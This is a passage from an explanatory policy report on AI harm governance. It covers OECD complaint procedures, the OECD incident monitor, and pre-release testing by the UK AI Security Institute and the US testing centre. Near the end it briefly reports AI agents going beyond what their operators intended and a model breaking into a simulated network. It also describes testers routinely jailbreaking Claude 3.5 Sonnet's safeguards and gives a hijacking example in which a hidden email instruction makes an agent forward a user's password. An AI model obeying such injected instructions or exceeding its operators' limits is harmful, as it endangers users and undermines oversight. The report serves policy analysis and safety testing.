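Other organisations are trying to measure disclosure independently. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 developers had made public about the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Its criteria include whether developers share information on how people use their models and whether they report incidents. Such information is closer to what the public needs to know than a description of a company's committees, and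 the review can assess developers even if they decline to fill in a form.

### Due diligence and complaints

The Hiroshima code gives people no way to complain about a company that breaks it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an academic article, proposes adding specific means of redress for AI harms. The OECD already has a complaint procedure under a separate instrument, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which set out how companies that operate across borders should behave.

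On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which connects these Guidelines with the AI Principles. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business causes or contributes to, and dealing with it. The OECD sets out six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into company policies and management.
2. Identify actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
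4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell people what the company has done.
6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate.

The last step goes beyond most of what companies report under the Hiroshima code, and the OECD considers remedies a weak point of existing frameworks for managing AI risk. But the Guidance is voluntary. OECD Watch, a civil society network, had lobbied for stronger wording. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it expresses disappointment that the final text fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, but still judges the text a useful resource.

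Governments that adhere to the Guidelines run offices called National Contact Points, which must handle complaints that a company has not met the standards. Individuals and organisations from any country can complain to the contact point of a country where the company operates or is based. The UK contact point first decides whether to accept the case and then offers mediation. If mediation fails, it may examine the complaint, and it publishes its decision.

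Suppose the app in the cloned-voice fraud belongs to a multinational company. The victim could complain that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent such fraud. In mediation, he could ask the company to compensate him and to require proof of consent before it clones anyone's voice. If the company agreed, he would get more than he could under the AI Principles or the Hiroshima code. If it refused, he might still get a published finding against it and recommendations for change. But the contact point could not order a payment or fine the company, and OECD Watch (2024) warns in its guide for complainants that the system is voluntary for companies.

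The procedure can also fail much earlier. FIDH's *Filing a complaint at the NCP*, a guide from a human rights federation, reports that some contact points reject a complaint when the company refuses mediation, which in effect gives the company a veto. Complaints have also failed because they concerned harm that a company's plans might cause. That would be a serious obstacle to challenging a dangerous model before its release.

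No complaint about generative AI appears to be publicly known as of late 2026. But each contact point handles its own cases, so one could exist without attracting attention abroad.

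## How are AI harms recorded across countries?

The OECD tracks AI harm around the world mainly by collecting news reports. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, according to the OECD. The monitor is useful for finding examples of harm but unreliable for estimating how much harm occurs. The OECD has also defined what counts as an AI incident and designed a standard form for reporting one, though using the form is voluntary.

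### What counts as an incident

The definitions date from May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
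- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, and disinformation as a breach of rights. An incident can also happen before a product exists, for example if a developer infringes copyright while training a model.

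A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm of the other two kinds. Each country can decide what "serious" means. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed.

Three cases show how the definitions work. An employee of South Korea's procurement service uploaded photographs of 189 members of its evaluation committees to ChatGPT while developing an AI system. This was an incident because it breached their privacy. If ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, that was a serious incident, because a person died and indirect causes count. In Bulgaria, the ombudsman warned that a proposed system that would automatically flag disability decisions for review could cause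 people to wrongly lose their payments. This was a hazard because nobody had yet lost payments.

The words "indirectly" and "plausibly" can be read broadly. The airline Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs and outsource the work, partly because of AI, and the monitor listed the plan as an incident in November 2026. A month later it listed a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit as a hazard. Perset and Aranda wanted each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address. That is reasonable for a definition that many governments will adapt, but the monitor has to apply one reading to the whole world.

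### How a news story becomes an entry

Software does nearly all of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
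2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if its summary suggested an incident.
4. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and the type of harm.
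5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The OECD says its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* records around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure better fits the monitor's totals, which rose from about 18,935 on 10 November 2026 to about 19,533 on 1 December, or about 28 a day.

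The OECD does not independently verify the news stories, and some of the labels are wrong. One entry from November 2026 describes hackers in Hyderabad, India, using AI to commit "significant financial fraud", yet the model classed it as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. Another, on the OECD list for 1 December, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network, but labels it as actual harm. Newer models might make fewer such mistakes, but they would still depend on what the press chose to cover.

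### What the monitor misses and what it counts twice

Most AI harm is never reported in the news. Americans' complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 alone outnumber the monitor's entries for all countries, years and types of harm combined. The OECD acknowledges this problem in its overview, *AI Incidents*, explaining that it started with the media because many incidents are not public.

The amount of harm an entry represents also varies widely. The OECD's *AI Misuse Drives Surge in Child Sexual Abuse Content Online* (2026) is about a report on more than 8,000 abusive images and videos, and its *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) covers a year of deepfakes. Each counts as one entry, as does a fake photograph of two South Korean actors on a date.

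Language is a further source of bias, though its size is hard to judge. The language filter on the OECD's monitor offers only Arabic, English, French and German. The monitor does include events from Korea, Türkiye and Bulgaria, but local cases are probably easier to miss. The AI Incident Database (2026), an independent collection of cases, stresses the value of reporting in languages other than English because many scams imitate a person or institution that only local people would recognise.

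The method also inflates the count because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. This matters most for scandals that stay in the news, since each new lawsuit or investigation can add an entry even if nobody has suffered new harm. On 1 December 2026, for example, the monitor listed as an incident a lawsuit by New Mexico over sexual images made by Grok, about 11 months after the wave of Grok deepfakes that led Ofcom to investigate X.

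The software can also fail to match stories that appear on the same day. Two entries for 1 December describe what appear to be the same AI-assisted attacks on Canadian government networks. The first covers only those attacks, while the second combines them with the GPT-6 test, which took place in the UK. Someone counting cyberattacks would find two incidents, although there was only one real attack and the other event was an experiment.

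### Does more coverage mean more harm?

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the media reports in the monitor's data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then groups the themes by whether their share of the coverage rose, fell or came and went.

A type of harm can make up a smaller share of reports even as the number of reports about it rises. If privacy accounted for 100 of 1,000 reports in one year and 200 of 4,000 in a later one, the number of privacy reports would double, but their share would fall from 10% to 5%.

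The total number of reports is no better as a measure of harm. It rises when more people use AI, when editors become more interested in it, and when a case like Grok leads to weeks of follow-up stories. Researchers who work on the monitor tried to allow for this by comparing incidents with all AI-related events in the news. According to the OECD, they told a conference in Singapore in January 2026 that reported incidents were growing in number but stable as a share of those events. The monitor's page now shows incidents falling as a share of AI news.

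These comparisons weaken the argument that rising coverage proves AI is becoming more dangerous. They don't show that it is becoming safer, because the denominator is also a measure of news coverage. More stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the rate even if fraud had doubled. Calculating a true rate of harm would require the number of people harmed and the number exposed, which the monitor doesn't collect.

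The choice of method also greatly affects the total. People review each case before it enters the AI Incident Database, which added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At 30 a day, the OECD's monitor would have added nearly 2,800 entries in the same three months. The AI Incident Database also draws on the news, and it shows a strong shift towards generative AI. TIME reported in January 2026 that, since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

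### A standard form for reporting

Asking the people involved is one way to depend less on journalists. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a common form that governments and others could use in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls, and reduced them to 29, of which seven are mandatory.

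The OECD promoted the form in *From deepfake scams to biased AI* with the case of a woman who believed she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. Fraudsters sent her deepfake videos and AI-generated images, then asked for small sums and later for larger ones. She lost €830,000. If reported on the form, her case might look like this:

| Field | Mandatory? | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Fraud using deepfakes of Brad Pitt |
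| Description | Yes | Fraudsters posed as the actor online and asked for money |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Intentional misuse |
| Who is reporting | Yes | The victim |
| Supporting material | Yes | Messages, images, videos and bank records |
| Severity | Yes | Serious incident, if her country considers the loss serious |
| Type of harm | Yes | Economic and psychological |
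| Amount of harm | No | €830,000 |
| Task of the AI system | No | Content generation |
| Name and version of the AI system | No | Blank, unless police have identified it |
| Developer or deployer | No | Blank, for the same reason |
| Action taken | No | Authorities are trying to recover the money |

If filled in, the two blank fields would help most to prevent another fraud, because they would show which company's safeguards had failed. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, and a victim is unlikely to know which tool a criminal used. But the date and country are also optional, and even a developer could submit a valid report without naming its product.

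The woman could not yet send her report to the monitor, because the OECD is still developing a way to accept submissions. Even when it accepts them, a report will not oblige anyone to investigate, answer her or return her money. Perset and colleagues offer no guidance on how companies or governments should respond to an incident. They intend the form to complement national reporting schemes. A few jurisdictions set reporting duties and deadlines by law, but the OECD cannot require them to use its questions.

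### What makes reporting change behaviour

Other industries have decades of experience in recording incidents. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that reporting systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because people are less willing to admit a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it.

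The best-known system for learning from safety problems is in aviation. Pilots and other staff report problems to the US space agency, NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were evidently not enough without the industry's support.

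AI companies may be more like the railroads. They compete fiercely, are reluctant to share details of their models and training data, and have almost no labour unions like those that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in a bank, a school or a hospital, so many more people would have to take part in reporting.

There is better evidence that compulsory reporting can protect people when companies would prefer to stay quiet. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of US state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In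 states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" would also give companies a lot of room to dispute whether they had to report a harm.

Compulsory systems generally cover only severe harm, so they miss the more common warning signs. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. The equivalent for generative AI might be a week-long failure in a filter against voice cloning that an engineer discovers before any fraudster does. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers this, but its monitor would record the failure only if a journalist found out. The hazards at the top of the monitor's list on 1 December 2026 were mostly forecasts and warnings, such as one from Denmark's central bank about cyberattacks.

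Governments that want to learn about both serious harm and near misses may need two channels: a legal duty to report serious harm to a regulator, and a confidential way to report near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. They would also need companies to pass on reports from the public. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Some AI developers give users no way to report harm, and some existing forms do not record what happened.

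Someone then has to find the cause of each serious failure and check that the remedy works. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory power, and companies cooperate partly to gain access to what it learns. Wei and Heim consider AI incident investigation still immature, and neither the monitor nor the form provides for such investigations.

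## How does the UK institute test AI models, and can it demand access?

The UK's AI Security Institute tries to find dangers in the most capable AI models by testing them before their developers release them. Leading companies cooperate with it, and it has found flaws that they could then fix. But it has no legal right to access a model and no power to stop a release, so it can only test a model before launch if the developer agrees.

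### From a taskforce to a security institute

The institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023, with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, and the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November. No other country had such a body, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. Sunak had promised that it would look at every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI.

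The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* says that by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the companies whose models it tests. By October 2026 it had over 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector. In 2025 the institute put its budget at £66 million a year, which is large for a public research body, though a company may spend several times as much on training a single leading model.

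The institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its independence, so ministers can enlarge, redirect or close it without a vote. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the department in July 2026, which led to questions in the House of Lords about AI funding and strategy, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). Narayan has since made his statements about the institute from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work.

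Ministers had already used this freedom on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it was to work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies. Its remit still covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In March 2025 it outlined its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.

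The new name therefore changed less than it might suggest, except for people whom a biased model treats unfairly. They can still turn to the privacy and equality regulators, but these mostly deal with products already in use and don't routinely test models before release.

### What happens in a test

If a company lets the institute test a new model before release, the two sides agree on which version the testers will use, how long they will have to test it, and what they must keep confidential. The company has the final say on these terms because it can always decline the testing.

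If a model refuses to write malware, the testers learn that its safeguards worked on that request, but not whether it can write malware. To measure that skill, they need a version with weaker safeguards. They also need to test the version that the public will get, to see how well its safeguards work.

The institute does much of its testing with software. It built a testing platform called Inspect and made it freely available in 2024, and several other national institutes and independent testers now use it. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. The simplest tasks are questions with known answers. In an agent task, the model gets software tools and a simulated computer system, and works through many steps on its own. A typical cyber task is to find a piece of text hidden on a machine that the model has to break into. This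 is easy to score because it only requires checking whether the model produced the text.

Other abilities are harder to score, so biologists, chemists and security specialists question the model at length, look for mistakes that an answer key would miss, and try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. The institute can also run an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model's help and another uses only the internet. Such a study comes closest to measuring what a model would add to a criminal's abilities, but it can take months, and few developers will delay a release that long.

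The institute gives its findings to the developer privately. If they arrive early enough, the developer can repair a safeguard or add one before the launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This is the best evidence that the arrangement makes models safer, but it is limited because the public can't see how many of those vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

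The public sees much less of the institute's test results than developers do. The first results it published, in May 2024, covered unnamed models already on the market. Later that year the institute reported carrying out "several" tests before release. But when Raconteur profiled it in *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, after its change of name, it had published performance tests for only two named models. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and companies would share less if they expected the government to publish their trade secrets. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell a model that did well from one that the institute never tested.

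### A test from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute ran both of those published tests jointly with its US counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The first covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Much more capable models have long since replaced it, so its scores are out of date, but few other tests show the method in such detail.

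The two institutes divided the work into four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They ran what they called "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). For comparison, they gave many of the same tasks to the model's previous version and to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives the following main scores.

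| Task | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

These figures are success rates, except in the third row, where 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result.

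Some of the differences are too small to mean much. In the US set of 40 hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The UK testers, using different tasks, found Sonnet ahead. A reader who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about which model was better at hacking, which is a good argument for having more than one tester.

The biological tests show how much a model's score depends on the tools testers give it. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, says Sonnet matched and at times outperformed human experts on some research tasks when it had access to software for analysing biological data. It did less well without those tools. A criminal could add tools too, so testing the model without them can underestimate the danger. MLex noted that the institutes published only the US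 results for biology.

Safeguards were the weakest area, and both institutes found that they could routinely get past the ones they tested. Both tried known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, and the UK testers added some of their own. A model can comply with a dangerous request in thousands of different wordings, so its replies can't be checked against an answer key. The US testers instead had a second language model grade the replies, and the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has an appendix on how they developed this automatic judge.

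The Center for AI Policy considered these results alarming. The institutes were calmer, pointing out that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Both reactions are fair, since Sonnet's safeguards were not unusually weak, but people relying on such safeguards still had reason to worry.

The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic before it released the model. Anthropic had agreed to share the model with them, but not to wait for approval before releasing it. The institutes described their findings as preliminary because their time and resources were limited, and they did not rule on whether the model was safe enough to release. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after customers had begun using the model.

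A month later US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards, so readers could not compare the two models in the area where Sonnet had done worst.

### What the institute has found since

The institute now publishes trends across many models as well as results for single ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024. Safeguards had also improved, though unevenly. The institute's experts bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but this took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

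The institute's best-known result concerns the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. The trends report had estimated that the length models could manage unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months, according to *UK AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a reference page that quotes the report. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above even that trend.

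If a model can handle one-hour tasks in January, its successors would be able to handle tasks of just under three hours by the following January under the estimate that task length doubles every eight months, or more than five hours if it doubles every five months.

Simulated systems often lack the security staff who would notice an intruder on a real network, so a model that completes longer tasks in tests may still fail in a real attack. The same skills also help defenders. In two pilot programmes, UK government experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 participating departments, according to Narayan. The speed of the trend makes testing difficult for the institute. A cyber test that took its staff months to design may be too easy by the time they use it, and results from six months earlier are of little use for judging the models on sale now.

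In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself each reported incidents in which AI agents under test or in development went beyond what their operators intended. The government has since committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

### What happens when a company says no

The institute is not a regulator. It cannot fine anyone or order a developer to hand over a model, answer questions, repair a fault or delay a launch.

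The institute's testers might conclude that an unreleased model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, while the developer insists that its safeguards are good enough. The testers could explain their evidence to the developer and warn ministers, who could call the chief executive. The institute could also publish its findings, at the risk of losing access to that company's next model. None of these steps would oblige the developer to delay the release. In October 2026 Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes this alongside a promise to legislate "wherever necessary", but the appeal had no legal force. Ofcom, by contrast, had a legal right to answers from X in the Grok case.

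In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley. Naming a developer that refused was about the strongest sanction available. The committee wanted the next government to do this, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*.

The White House caused a more serious interruption in September 2026, when it asked leading US developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed only after 17 days, and British ministers had to use persuasion to regain it. Narayan described talks with the companies and the US government that ran from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. By 12 October the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's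 Gemini 4 Argon.

Early in September, before this happened, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

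### The ten gaps that MPs found

On 18 November 2026 a committee of the House of Commons set out what it thought was missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps:

| Gap | What it means in practice |
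|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | No official threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release |
| Statutory access to models | The institute tests only what developers choose to share |
| Independent verification | Companies can make safety claims that nobody outside has checked |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | A company can run a dangerous model on its own systems before any release |
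| Evidence before release | Developers need not show that a model is safe before selling it |
| Compulsory incident reporting | A developer can keep a serious failure to itself |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Nobody can order a developer to hold back or withdraw a frontier model |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Developers can publish weights that nobody can later recall |
| Liability and redress | Victims may have no clear way to obtain compensation |
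| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who report dangers risk their jobs |

Only the second gap concerns the institute's access, and closing it alone would not achieve much. If the institute could demand access to any model but the government had no threshold for danger and no power to halt a release, ministers would be better informed but have the same limited options. The first gap may be the hardest to close. Testers can measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but they can't determine from that how much risk the public should accept. The committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should make that decision with advice from researchers.

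The gap on liability and redress relates most directly to harms people have already suffered. Testing a model before release does little for the man in the cloned-voice example unless it leads the developer to prevent the fraud, and once he has been defrauded, he needs someone who is required to compensate him.

The committee doubts that any single law could close all ten gaps. It suggests that the UK may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change. Regulators usually have to show that a company broke a particular rule, and most new models have appeared with abilities that no one had written rules for. A general duty would make developers responsible for anticipating harm,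 though courts would have to decide how much foresight is reasonable.

A select committee can't make law. The government by convention replies to such a report within about two months, which would be by mid-January 2027, and can reject any recommendation.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government had meanwhile taken a first step towards compulsory powers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the defences of essential services such as health, energy and transport. The bill began in the Commons and reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to use the bill against AI risks, including loss of control, and how organisations might identify and report near misses. The government tabled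 a new clause to the bill a week later.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the clause as a way for the government to understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that do not comply.

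The two accounts are compatible because a broad power can serve a narrow purpose. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, usually with less debate than the Act itself. Companies will therefore learn mainly from these later rules what they have to do and whether the clause gives the institute a right to test models.

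The clause would reach AI developers through the organisations they supply. Smith explains that if an energy company relied on a particular model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. This could cover a lot of frontier AI, because general-purpose models are used in so many products. But it would be poorly suited to dealing with a companion app that harms a teenager, or a voice-cloning service that no hospital or power station uses. The bill is about the security of essential services, and most of the fraud, sexual deepfakes and other harms of generative AI happen outside them.

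Smith's strongest complaint is about procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Ministers had been publicly "considering" the idea only two weeks earlier, so Parliament appears to have had little time to think about powers over companies worldwide.

The clause has no legal effect unless both Houses agree to it and the bill becomes an Act. In mid-November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still said the institute had no legal power to make companies share models, and the committee still listed both access and the power to halt deployment as gaps in the institute's powers.

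### Goodwill or a legal right?

There is a serious case for leaving access voluntary. Engineers are more likely to show testers a model's weaknesses if the testers can't use them in a prosecution. Wei and Heim found the same for incident reporting. Voluntary tests can also begin as soon as both sides agree. Under a legal power, a company might first dispute whether the law covers its model, then hand over only what the law requires. An institute could learn more from an early version shared willingly than from a finished model handed over under compulsion.

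The UK also has limited leverage. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a British order would depend heavily on the companies' wish to do business in Britain. A developer could respond by releasing its model there later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She takes this as a sign of regulation's drawbacks. The figures partly support her, since the EU has the stricter AI law and the higher rate. But the UK had no frontier AI law when companies held back that 7%, so other causes must have contributed, and a difference of four percentage points is a modest drawback if the rules prevent serious harm.

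The case against relying on voluntary cooperation has become stronger since 2024. The committee points out that it does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. This system works best with companies that are already careful. A developer that has something to hide or is rushing to beat a competitor has the most reason to refuse access, and faces no penalty for doing so.

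A legal right might not have prevented the 17-day interruption in 2026, though. Britain would have ordered US companies to share their models while the White House asked them not to, and it is far from certain that they would have obeyed the British order. The law would still have given the companies a reason to resist the White House request, and given British ministers more leverage than an invitation to Scotland. A legal right would help even less with Chinese models whose weights are published. The institute can test these without permission once they are available, but by then it is too late to prevent their release.

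A sensible compromise would be to keep the institute as a scientific body that companies can talk to, and to give a separate regulator the power to demand access when cooperation fails. Most companies would presumably continue to cooperate, since the regulator could otherwise order them to provide access. The institute would still have to tell the regulator about a serious danger, so companies could not always treat it as a confidential adviser, and the law would need to specify when it must pass information on.

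Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also rely less on early access. It could help British firms that test AI systems become trusted providers, and do more research on ways to verify a company's claims about how it developed and runs its models. Both would be useful even if another government interrupted access again, though neither would reveal what a particular unreleased model can do.

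## What can the US testing centre do?

Like the UK institute, the US government's testing centre looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, but it has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It can test models that companies choose to share and models that anyone can download, but it can't demand access or delay a release. During 2026 the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and computer security, took over the most important decisions about unreleased models.

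### From safety institute to "super intelligence" centre

The Biden administration founded the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page, reports that the institute had an initial budget of $10 million and worked with a consortium of more than 280 members.

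In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Within months, it and the UK jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

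On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI safety, but the US AI Safety Institute survived. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. It stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as the old mission under a new name.

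That is a fair description of the testing, which still covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the centre also has a commercial and diplomatic role. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. These roles can conflict, because a report of a serious flaw in an American model could give a foreign government a reason to regulate it.

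The centre gained access to more companies in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams at the centre by then, including ones for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents.

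The centre's latest name results from a presidential order of September 2026 that required every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the wording is confusing because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST now uses "SI agents" to mean the AI agents that companies are already training and selling.

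### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared them with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring). Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The main results, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were as follows.

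| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than US frontier models |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
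| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read while doing a task for a user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails might contain instructions to forward her password. The hijacked agents in the centre's simulation sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

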